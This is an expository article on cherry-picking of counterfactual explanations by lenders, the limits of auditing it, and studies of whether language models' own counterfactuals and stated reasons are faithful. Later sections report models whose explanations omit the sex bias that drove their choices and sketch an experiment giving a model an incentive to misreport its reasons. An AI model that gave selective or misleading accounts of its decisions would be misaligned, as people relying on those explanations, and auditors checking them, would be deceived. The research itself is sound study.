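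At this stage, a lender might switch from counterfactuals to a list of feature weights, although applicants who compare letters could notice the new format. Changing the search program or its settings is harder to notice. For example, the lender can stop DiCE from changing sex in its counterfactuals. Many programs also make random choices, so their counterfactuals differ between runs, and the lender can rerun a program until it likes the result. Every explanation it sends this way is still true of the model.

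A company may have reasons other than hiding discrimination for choosing one explanation over another. A recruiter could tell a rejected candidate that knowing the programming language Python would have got them an interview, and sell advertising space next to that explanation to a company that teaches Python. An employer could give older applicants advice that is harder to follow than the advice it gives people it wants to hire, even if its model treats both groups alike. Some providers might mean well and avoid explanations that reinforce stereotypes, but Goethals and colleagues doubt that unregulated companies should make that choice.

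Researchers call it fairwashing when a provider uses explanations to make an unfair model look fair. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a provider can do this even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if auditors rely on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists cherry-picking among seven root causes of harm from explanations. In its example, a bank explains a woman's loan refusal by citing her income, her time in the job and the size of the loan, but deliberately withholds that being a man would have been enough to get the loan approved.

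### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to the provider's specification, the full procedure behind an explanation. The specification includes a set F of models and a set M of search methods. For a person x, the admissible explanations are

E(x) = {m(f, x) : f in F, m in M}

where m(f, x) is the counterfactual that method m returns for model f. A method must always return the same answer to the same question, so a random search counts as a separate method for each random seed, the number that fixes its random choices.

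The specification also includes a utility function u(x, e), which scores each admissible explanation e, and a fixed rule for breaking ties. Together they put the explanations in a strict order. A reported explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first.

Motive doesn't matter under this definition. A clerk who sends the second-best counterfactual by mistake has cherry-picked, but a lender that openly excludes sex from its explanations has not, even if it adopted the rule to hide discrimination. Hinns and colleagues exclude the lender's case by assuming that the specification is sound and that the provider fixed it without looking at the explanations it would produce. They leave it to each field to decide what is sound.

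The definition depends heavily on that assumption. In the later examples, the provider secretly uses a ranking rule that penalises any change of sex, so the explanations it reports do rank first under that rule. They count as cherry-picked only relative to the rule it should have used, or the one it told the auditor about.

### Five candidates and two ranking rules

The paper illustrates the definition with a 30-year-old woman who has an income of €25,000 and a temporary job and does not get a loan. The search finds five valid counterfactuals.

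| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the lender's rule is to change as few features as possible, candidate 1 ranks first and reporting any other is cherry-picking. Candidate 1 changes the woman's gender, which the lender would rather not mention. (The paper says that the lender therefore reports candidate 4, but that one changes her gender too. Only candidates 2 and 3 leave it alone.)

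The lender can report candidate 3 and tell the auditor that it ranks counterfactuals by distance. For this second rule, Hinns and colleagues rescale income and age so that each ranges from 0 to 1 across the woman and the five candidates. A change of gender or type of job counts as 1. Candidate 3 has a distance of √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025, while candidate 1 has a distance of √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044. Candidate 3 is slightly closer, so the lender seems to have followed an ordinary rule.

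The lender chose that rule after seeing the candidates. Hinns and colleagues use the term "omittance" for cases like this, in which a provider withholds or selectively reports parts of its real procedure.

Candidate 3's win depends on how distance is measured and scaled. If the distance measure added up absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues' does, candidates 1 and 3 would tie at 1.3. The scaling also depends on which candidates are on the list. Without candidates 2 and 5, which rank fourth and last by distance, the oldest age would be 32 instead of 35. One extra year would then count as 0.5 instead of 0.2, candidate 3's distance would rise to 1.12, and candidate 1 would win. A lender can therefore change the winner by adding or removing counterfactuals that would not win themselves. An auditor should be suspicious of any rule that sets its scale from the candidates instead of from a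 fixed population.

Counting features creates a different problem, because candidates 2, 3 and 4 tie. Ignatiev and colleagues report a median of 19 tied counterfactuals per prediction, which suggests that such ties are common. Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a sign of a poor ranking rule.

### When the provider states its whole procedure

An auditor with full access receives the provider's code, models, data, seeds and ranking rule. Hinns and colleagues simulated this with the Adult data, a random forest and DiCE's random search. The provider runs the search with ten seeds, which gives ten counterfactuals for each person, and says that it reports the nearest. In reality, it reports the nearest one that leaves sex, relationship and marital status unchanged. (The paper prints the penalty in this secret rule with the wrong sign, as a utility of plus 100,000, which would favour the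 counterfactuals the provider wants to hide.)

The auditor runs the same ten searches for the first ten people in the test data and finds that some of the reported counterfactuals are not the nearest. Two counterfactuals are rarely exactly the same distance away, so the auditor can tell whenever the provider skips the nearest one.

In the next example, the provider claims to report the counterfactual that changes the fewest features. The auditor finds no violation among the first ten people, because each reported counterfactual changes as few features as the best of the ten. Among the first 100, the auditor finds eight reported counterfactuals that change more features than necessary.

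An audit of ten random cases is too small to reliably find a discrepancy that occurs in 8% of decisions, because it would miss the discrepancy with a probability of 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. With 36 cases, the probability falls to about 5%. The auditor also needs to choose the cases, since a provider that knows which ones will be checked can follow its stated rule for only those.

The auditor in this example compares only the number of features changed, although the definition also requires a rule for breaking ties. Without a tie-breaking rule, a provider can hide sex in every tie and still follow its stated rule. If the provider had to report the tied counterfactual with the lowest seed number, the auditor could check for that exact counterfactual. The auditor would then catch a provider that passed over an earlier counterfactual because it mentioned sex, even in cases that now pass the audit.

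### When the seeds are missing

An auditor with partial access lacks some of this information. The provider may share its code but not its seeds, or keep the model private and only answer queries. The auditor then cannot reproduce each explanation exactly and has to check instead whether the reported ones look typical of the stated method.

Hinns and colleagues tested whether restricting the search visibly affects the quality of the explanations. They trained the model with 50 seeds and ran the search with 50 seeds. For each seed, they did one run with all features free to change and one with the sensitive features held fixed. This gave 100 pairs of runs, and every run produced explanations for the same 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one.

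This can happen even though every counterfactual open to the restricted search is also open to the unrestricted one, because DiCE's random search stops at the first counterfactual it finds, not the best one. It replaces one feature with a value from another person's record, then tries two features, then more, until a combination reverses the decision. With fewer features to try, it sometimes reaches a short explanation sooner. An auditor therefore can't assume that an unusually good set of explanations was produced honestly.

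Proximity and plausibility were similarly sensitive to the seeds. Changing the search seed had a larger effect than changing the model seed, and switching DiCE versions had a larger effect than either.

The evidence is narrow because it comes mainly from one data set, one type of model and one family of search programs. The results of a search that stops at its first success also probably depend more on chance than those of most searches. The providers were simulated, so the experiments show that cherry-picking would be hard to detect in such averages, but they don't measure how often real lenders do it.

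The experiments also test a weak form of detection, which compares the average sparsity, proximity and plausibility of the explanations but not how often they mention the sensitive features. Suppose ordinary runs of the stated method mention sex in 5% of cases. The probability that 100 independent explanations never mention it is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. An auditor who can run the code with other seeds could make this comparison without knowing the provider's seed. *X Hacking* (2024), a paper about searching for models with convenient explanations, proposes a similar check, in which a reviewer builds many reasonable models, draws a histogram of their explanations and looks at where the reported one falls. A careful provider could still get past such a check by hiding sex in only some of the cases where it matters.

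If a provider using a random forest had to report the result of an exact search, such as that of Khouna and colleagues, the search seed would no longer matter, except perhaps for ties. The auditor would still need the model and an agreed distance measure. In Khouna and colleagues' method, the user sets a penalty for changing each feature, so a provider that set a very high penalty for sex would rarely have to report a counterfactual that changes it.

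### When there are only explanations

Applicants who pool their letters, or a journalist who collects them, may have no access to the model or the explanation method. Hinns and colleagues conclude that detecting cherry-picking from explanations alone is infeasible under almost all realistic conditions.

They support this with a proposition. If every conceivable model and method is admissible, then so is every conceivable explanation. To show that a reported explanation ranks first, the auditor would have to show that none of the others is better, and in general no finite procedure can do that.

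The proof depends mostly on this assumption, which allows even a method that ignores the model and returns whatever the lender likes. The "better" alternatives therefore include statements that are false of the particular model that made the decision. Hinns and colleagues also point out that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of distinct explanations for a person is usually finite, though enormous.

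They add that an auditor may have to check every admissible explanation to clear a provider, but needs only one better explanation to find it at fault. This matters more for an audit than the proposition does, because the proposition shows that explanations alone cannot clear a provider, but not that they can never be enough to find one at fault.

The invented lender in the earlier example takes ten points off every woman's score, so it refuses a woman with an income of £60,000 but approves a man with the same record. Suppose the lender promises to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, and tells her that £68,000 and five years in the job would have been enough. If she and the man compare their records and decisions, they can prove that the lender broke its promise, because changing her sex alone would have reversed the decision. But if the lender had told her that £80,000 would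 have been enough, they could not prove this, since that counterfactual also changes only one feature.

Such a pair is rare when records contain many features. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study auditors who see only a sample of people with their decisions and explanations. Their results concern explanations that describe how the model behaves in a region around a person, as LIME and Anchors do. To check such an explanation, the auditor needs to see other people in the same region. The number of cases needed provably grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population that each region covers. If a region covers one person in a million, the auditor needs on the order of a million cases. In an artificial example with 14 features, any linear explanation that is even moderately accurate covers at most one person in 1.6 million.

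This result does not apply to counterfactuals, because a counterfactual is a claim about a single point, which an auditor can check with one query to the model. But the claim that a counterfactual ranks first is also a claim about every other point, and pooled letters provide very little information about most of them.

*XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) reports a more optimistic result for an auditor who chooses the cases and receives both a decision and an explanation for each. It finds counterfactuals extremely helpful for testing how sensitive a linear classifier is to a feature. If the counterfactual is the nearest by squared distance, it changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so one explanation reveals the relative weights of all the features. If sex has a nonzero weight, for example, it will appear in the explanation. This inference fails if the provider reports some other counterfactual,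 so the result is of little use against the providers an auditor has most reason to suspect.

### What explanations reveal about a simple model

Hinns and colleagues describe one exception to their pessimism about detection. If the provider says it uses a simple type of model, an auditor may find that the reported explanations are too complicated for any model of that type.

In their example, a model uses only income and gender, with gender recorded as 0 or 1. It approves an application if either the gender is 1 or the income is above €50,000, but not both. An applicant with gender 0 and an income of €40,000 learns that a higher income would have led to approval. An applicant with gender 1 and an income of €60,000 learns that a lower income would have led to approval. No linear model can produce both explanations, because it gives income a single weight, so a higher income either helps everyone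 or hurts everyone. If the provider claimed to use a linear model, the two explanations together would disprove it.

The paper states the general result in terms of the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of points that models in the family can label with every possible combination of yes and no. For linear models with two features, it is 3. The paper's proposition is that a report is inconsistent with the stated family if its explanations would require a higher VC dimension than the family has.

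This formulation is awkward because VC dimension is a property of a family of models, not of a particular set of answers. It is more useful to check whether any model of the stated type fits all the reported facts. For a linear model, each letter gives two inequalities, one for the refusal at the person's real values and one for the approval at the counterfactual values. Linear programming can determine whether any set of weights satisfies the inequalities from all the letters.

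This test can detect a provider that lies about its model or invents explanations, but passing it is no evidence against cherry-picking. If a lender uses one linear model, all its valid counterfactuals are consistent with that model, however selectively it reports them. Such a lender could give a woman counterfactuals about her income, never give her one about her sex, and still always pass.

### Following a procedure and disclosing everything

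Even an auditor with all the code can establish only that the reported explanations follow from the stated procedure. The provider may have tried 50 seeds and three search programs, then written a specification that lists only one of each. When the auditor runs it, every explanation matches. Hinns and colleagues stress that a successful reproduction cannot show that the provider left nothing out.

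Making the lender commit to its model before the customer applies can close part of this gap. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can fix the settings of the explanation method in the same way. With each explanation, the lender then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify that the explanation was computed correctly from the committed model but reveals nothing else about that model.

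Their system also prevents the lender from choosing the seed that determines the random choices. The lender commits to one random number, the customer then sends another, and the seed is the sum of the two. The lender cannot know this sum when it commits, and it cannot change its number afterwards.

They built the system for LIME and tested it on small neural networks, with two layers of 16 neurons, and small forests of five or six trees. Producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took about a tenth of a second. They did not apply the system to counterfactuals, but one of their variants of LIME starts with a crude counterfactual search. It moves outwards from the person in five random directions until the decision changes, and keeps the closest point it finds. Proofs for this variant took just under five minutes to produce and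 0.3 seconds to check, so proofs for simple counterfactual methods seem feasible.

A commitment does not constrain choices the lender made before it. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a lender from training a model to give innocent explanations for biased decisions. The lender does not need to train a model specially for this purpose. *X Hacking* describes an automated search for a model that is as accurate as an ordinary random forest but whose SHAP values do not rank the forest's most important feature in the top three. The search found one within an hour for 15 of 23 data sets, and in less than six minutes for 14 of those. A lender could run such a search first and then commit to the model it finds. The paper suggests that plans registered in advance could help if they cover all the models and settings that the search could explore.

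### Fixing the choices in advance

Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should reduce the provider's choices instead of trying to detect misuse afterwards. They want providers to disclose every setting, every seed and the computing budget. The budget matters because a search that stops early may miss the counterfactual that mentions sex. They recommend stating the budget as a number of evaluations or iterations, since a time limit gives different results on different computers.

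When a search has to be random, one proposal is to have a policy determine the seeds, for example through a list declared in advance or a protocol that combines several seeds. How much this restricts a provider depends on how many people each seed must be used for. Suppose each search has an independent 20% chance of mentioning the applicant's sex. A provider that wants a seed for which none of ten explanations mentions sex will need about nine attempts on average, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 11%. For 100 explanations, it will need about five billion. But if the provider can choose a new seed for each applicant, it will usually need only one or two attempts per person. Requiring providers to disclose their seeds therefore achieves little unless they must also use the same seeds for everyone.

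Standards for each sector would go further. All banks, for example, might have to use the same ranking rule, search methods, types of model and list of changes that count as feasible. Goethals and colleagues also want governments to agree on which method to use in each situation, the people affected to have a say, and independent auditors to check compliance. They expect this to take time and would require providers to disclose their method and settings in the meantime.

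A common standard would have prevented the lender in the five-candidate example from switching rules, but any fault in the standard would affect every lender. The most likely fault is a reasonable-looking rule that excludes features people cannot change, such as sex and age, which a regulator might adopt to make explanations useful as recourse. Even if every lender followed this rule exactly and none cherry-picked, no explanation would reveal discrimination by sex. A dishonest lender could also learn from a published standard which search method to train its model against, as Slack and colleagues' attack requires.

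Disclosure also has drawbacks. Martens and colleagues note that even a single counterfactual can reveal a bank's income threshold, and that detailed explanations of fraud detection help fraudsters avoid it.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to audit other models and varied how much access each had. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to a different input as its real response. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. They did not study counterfactuals, and a cherry-picked counterfactual is a true statement, unlike the false responses in their first task.

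Their second result suggests that an auditor who suspects discrimination should not start from the lender's explanations. If the auditor can query the model, they can take each refused woman's record, change only her sex and see whether the decision changes. This test requires no seeds, ranking rule or knowledge of the search method. The lender cannot influence it by choosing what to report, provided it answers the queries with the model it really uses. The test can still miss discrimination through related features. In the Adult data, a record that lists someone as a "wife" still reveals her sex after the auditor has changed the sex entry to male, so the auditor has to decide which other features to change with it.

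## Language models that state their own counterfactuals

Someone who gets a decision from a large language model can ask it what would have changed the decision. The model then writes the counterfactual as an edited version of the text it was given. Nobody has to run a separate search program or choose a distance measure.

Search programs normally test a counterfactual on the model before they return it. A language model that writes a counterfactual about its own decision usually does not test it, so its explanation can be false as well as selective.

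### The fresh-session test

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to reverse the sentiment of a paragraph with as few edits as possible. Later studies use much the same test. The tester asks the model for a decision about a text, then for an edited text that would have led to a different decision. The tester then checks whether the counterfactual is valid by giving the edited text to the same model in a fresh session and asking for a decision again.

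The session has to be fresh because the earlier conversation reveals which answer the tester expects. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran the last step both in a fresh session and with the earlier conversation included, using seven open models and six data sets. On school mathematics problems, none of the counterfactuals from Mistral Small 24B were valid in a fresh session, but 86% seemed valid with the conversation included. Including the conversation can also lower the figure. For Llama 3.3 70B, validity on decisions such as whether to grant a loan was 90% in a fresh session and 77% with the conversation included.

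The mathematics results partly measure the models' skill at arithmetic. In the paper's example, a Llama model correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a parcel, then had to change the problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26 in a fresh session. On film reviews, where the models only had to judge whether the writer liked the film, five of the seven produced valid counterfactuals more than 90% of the time.

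### Large edits that work and small edits that fail

A language model can easily reach a high validity rate by making large edits. If the invented lender used one, the model could tell every refused applicant that an income of £500,000, 20 years in the job and no debts would have been enough. This would be true, but the applicant would learn almost nothing about the decision from it.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore measured how much larger the edits were than necessary. They described simple cases in words, using two to four features, and had each model make a decision for every possible combination of feature values. This gave them the model's whole decision boundary, so they could look up the nearest counterfactual for any case.

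There were three data sets:

- 1,920 people, described by age and education, with the model predicting whether they earned over $50,000
- 1,600 houses, described by floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, with the model predicting whether they cost over $1.5 million
- 1,936 patients, described by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, with the model predicting heart disease

The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them.

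The researchers measured changes with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results. Going from three bedrooms to five covers half the range of one of the four features, so it counts as 0.125. The excess distance is the distance to the model's counterfactual minus the distance to the nearest one.

Each model wrote counterfactuals under two instructions. The first asked for an edit that would change the decision, and the second asked for the smallest such edit and explained how the researchers would measure its size. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid under the first instruction, but only about 40% were under the second.

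| o3's results | Excess distance, free | Excess distance, minimal | Nearest counterfactual found, free | Nearest counterfactual found, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 17.5% |

The other models followed the same pattern. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% with the free instruction to 36% with the minimal one. Across all models and data sets, the models found the nearest counterfactual in 2.9% of cases with the free instruction and 14.9% with the minimal one.

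The small excess distances under the minimal instruction overstate how well the models did, because Mayne and colleagues averaged them over valid counterfactuals only. A tiny edit changes the decision only if the case was already close to the boundary, and then it cannot overshoot by much. A model that always made tiny edits would therefore get a low excess distance even if it had no information about where its boundary was.

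The free edits often used extreme values. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

Mayne and colleagues tested several possible causes of the failures. One was that the models' decisions might be too unstable to predict. They asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50. Rewording the request for a counterfactual in 20 ways did not help either. Difficulty with the distance formula may have held back some models, but o3 and both DeepSeek models picked the nearest of four houses at least 98% of the time.

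The most likely cause is that the models did not predict their own decisions. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that the larger DeepSeek model wrote before answering. In these texts, the model compared distances correctly but treated the decision boundary as belonging to another model that it could not inspect. Telling it to predict its own decision for each candidate raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

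### Why text has more counterfactuals than a table

These experiments used tables turned into sentences, which limited the number of possible edits in a way that ordinary text does not. Suppose a model refuses a loan to an applicant who writes, "I started a new job in March and still owe money on two cards." Its counterfactual could move the start date back five years or delete the debt. Each edit suggests a different reason for the refusal, and each could be worded in many ways.

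There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, argue that no single measure captures how similar two texts are, and use two. The first compares the meanings of the texts as another neural network represents them. The second is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text.

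Edit distance can be counted in words or characters, and the choice can change which counterfactual is nearest. For example, "The film was good" can be made negative by changing it to "The film was bad" or "The film was not good". Counted in words, the distances are 1/4 and 1/5, so "not good" is nearer. Counted in characters, including spaces, they are 3/17 and 4/21, so "bad" is nearer. For tabular data, dividing by the spread of each feature solves this kind of problem, but words have no such common scale.

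Models also differ in how much they rewrite. In experiments by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues on decisions about people, Mistral Small 24B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 both reached 84% validity. The valid edits had an average edit distance of 14% for Mistral and 30% for DeepSeek. Some of that gap may come from different decision boundaries, but a user sees only the explanation.

Finally, a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different edit each time. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured a similar instability in the reasons models name. When models recommended financial advisers and named their three main reasons in their own words, the reasons and their order varied a great deal between repeated queries, with an instability score of 0.929. Making the models choose from a fixed list of 18 features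 reduced the score to 0.235. Part of the difference must come from wording, since a model can call the same feature "wealth" one time and "assets" the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that tests of self-explanations should allow for this variation instead of relying on a single run.

The wording of the request also affects the edit. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which were already old by 2026, on film reviews and pairs of sentences. When asked to identify the key evidence before editing, the models made smaller edits that more closely matched the passages human annotators had marked, but these edits changed the model's decision less often. Readers would probably find them more convincing, even though they were less reliable as descriptions of the model.

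### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

In the same study, validity rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues state that smaller models produced valid counterfactuals more often, but in their main results the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons within a model family. Size alone may not be enough. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, and point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another session.

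Several groups have since added such a reward. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to say whether removing part of a question, such as a hint, would change their answer. They determined the correct responses by running the model with and without that part.

This training changes the model, so it might learn to describe how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling* with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it on facts about its earlier behaviour while constraining its behaviour to stay close to the original. Where its old and new behaviour differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the constraint, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

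Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that lets another model predict their answers to altered questions. gpt-oss-120b improved by 35 points when the alteration was a planted hint, but by only 2 points for more general alterations. Hints are an easy test because the researchers already know what might have influenced the model.

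*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for a wider range of causes in real conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's misleading parameter names, "max" and "min", caused most of these errors. When an investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

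The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both improved a lot, including on a new source of conversations. They came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations, but did not clearly beat it.

This training covers only part of the task of generating a counterfactual, because someone else proposes the edit. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write open-ended explanations, in which they could propose their own edits. These explanations helped weak models predict the trained model's behaviour but misled strong ones with specific, confident counterfactuals that were often wrong.

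It is also unclear whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. Li and colleagues found that a model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and found no such advantage.

If a user can query the model, testing an edit is safer than trusting the model's prediction about it. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a language model revise its counterfactual over several rounds of feedback, and reports a better balance between validity and small edits than three earlier methods. The revised counterfactuals are more reliable because they depend less on the model's knowledge of itself.

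### Predicting other decisions from an explanation

A counterfactual describes the model's decision about one altered input, whereas an explanation in ordinary language suggests its decisions about many. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect the model to answer that starfish swim too, and the explanation is misleading if the model does not.

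Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model decided about a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted what it would decide about a similar case from the same data, which differed in at most two features. They made this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

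gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6 of the 20 remaining percentage points, or 30%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained useful information. But 5% to 15% of them were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading them.

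Most of this benefit did not depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision, the gain of 30% to 36% fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. A sensible account of why anyone might make the decision was therefore nearly as useful as the model's own.

Pawar and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They changed one feature of a client at a time and recorded how often the recommended adviser changed. In 57.6% of responses, a feature the model had not named affected the recommendation more than at least one of the three it had named. When the models rated the risk of prompts instead, this happened in 25.8% of responses.

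The first figure probably exaggerates the problem. Each client had 15 unnamed features, and the researchers compared the highest-scoring of these with the lowest-scoring of the three named ones. They tested each change only three times, so chance would sometimes put an unnamed feature ahead of a named one. The prompts, by contrast, contained only three or four risks each, so there were far fewer unnamed ones to compare.

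### Error, arbitrary choice and aim

When a model's own counterfactual misleads, the model may have mispredicted its behaviour, picked arbitrarily among many valid edits, or selected an edit that serves some aim, such as making a decision look fair. These causes call for different remedies, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Errors in the counterfactuals that language models state about their own decisions are well established, at least for models up to mid-2025. A stated counterfactual is false if its edit does not change the model's decision in a fresh session under any of 50 wordings of the question.

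There is also good evidence that the choice among valid edits can be arbitrary. A model that answers with the largest possible house gives a true counterfactual, but that choice has little to do with where its decision boundary lies. The studies above mostly test a single edit for each case and request. To measure how arbitrary the choice is, researchers could ask a model for many counterfactuals for one decision, test each in a fresh session and count how many different reasons the valid ones suggest.

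No one has demonstrated that a language model selects among counterfactuals to serve an aim. The closest evidence comes from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), which studied GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, now the other candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex.

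GPT-5.2 did something similar in a moral dilemma that Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe. A car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

We would expect a provider that cherry-picks to make omissions that always favour the same impression, but this pattern does not prove that the model has an aim. A model trained on human writing could leave out sex simply because people rarely admit to prejudice when they explain a decision. The omissions also don't always involve protected attributes. When models predicted incomes, changes in education and occupation made highly misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race and age made little difference.

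Mayne, Kang and colleagues leave open how models behave when they have an incentive to misreport their reasons. An experiment could create one, for example by telling a model that its employer will be sued if an explanation mentions sex. If the model then stopped offering valid edits that change sex, but still produced them when asked directly, neither error nor arbitrary choice would explain the omission.

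## Giving people several counterfactuals instead of one

Wachter and colleagues advised giving people several varied counterfactuals, and many later researchers have agreed. Having several gives people more options to act on, but also more information that they could misunderstand.

### What readers infer from a counterfactual

Readers may take a counterfactual about a model as a fact about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this with a story about a friend called Tom who wants a higher salary. They asked 93 people in Britain and Ireland about nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and an office plant. A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had predicted Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also received a counterfactual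 for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants rated how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. Those who had seen counterfactuals made stronger recommendations than either of the other groups, except for the degree and the choice between public and private sector, which people already recommended without any explanation. But the counterfactual group's expectations that people with these factors earn more were no stronger than those of the group that saw only the prediction. The counterfactuals seem to have changed what people believed about causes but not about correlations.

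In a second experiment, half of the 271 participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe these correlations, not what causes a higher salary. Among people who saw counterfactuals, the note weakened the recommendations enough that they no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only a prediction. The counterfactuals had a fairly small effect in the first experiment, and Tešić and Hahn inferred beliefs about causes from the advice people gave. Still, each participant in the explanation groups saw nine counterfactuals for one prediction, so seeing many does not prevent the mistake.

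A loan applicant's position differs from Tom's because the lender's model makes the decision. If that model gave higher scores to people with office plants, buying one would help the applicant get the loan, but it would be wrong to conclude that office plants make people better at repaying. A warning about correlation would need careful wording, since an applicant could take it to mean that the recommended change will not work.

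Readers also have to guess what happens if they almost reach the values in a counterfactual. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared counterfactuals that give one exact value per feature with ones that give a range. An application whose values all fall within the ranges is certain to succeed. The researchers showed 252 Americans a series of refused loan applications with four features each. Each person saw exact values or ranges, presented as a table, as sentences or on number lines.

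Twelve questions tested whether participants could pick out a change that would lead to approval, predict the decision on a new application, and tell which feature of an approved application was closest to causing a refusal.

| | Exact values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding (of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident predictions (of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

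The form of presentation had no significant effect on understanding, but people who saw number lines finished about two minutes faster than those who read sentences.

Part of the gap in correct answers comes from the test itself. Many questions concerned applications that did not match the exact values, and a counterfactual with exact values gives no information about those. Without that information, 45 of the 125 people who saw exact values said they relied on closeness, assuming that an application similar to the counterfactual would probably succeed. An applicant to the invented lender who reasoned this way might apply with an income of £59,000 instead of £60,000, score 29.5 and be refused. The range "£60,000 or more" prevents this mistake but, like the single value, leaves out the other routes to approval.

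### One counterfactual compared with 23

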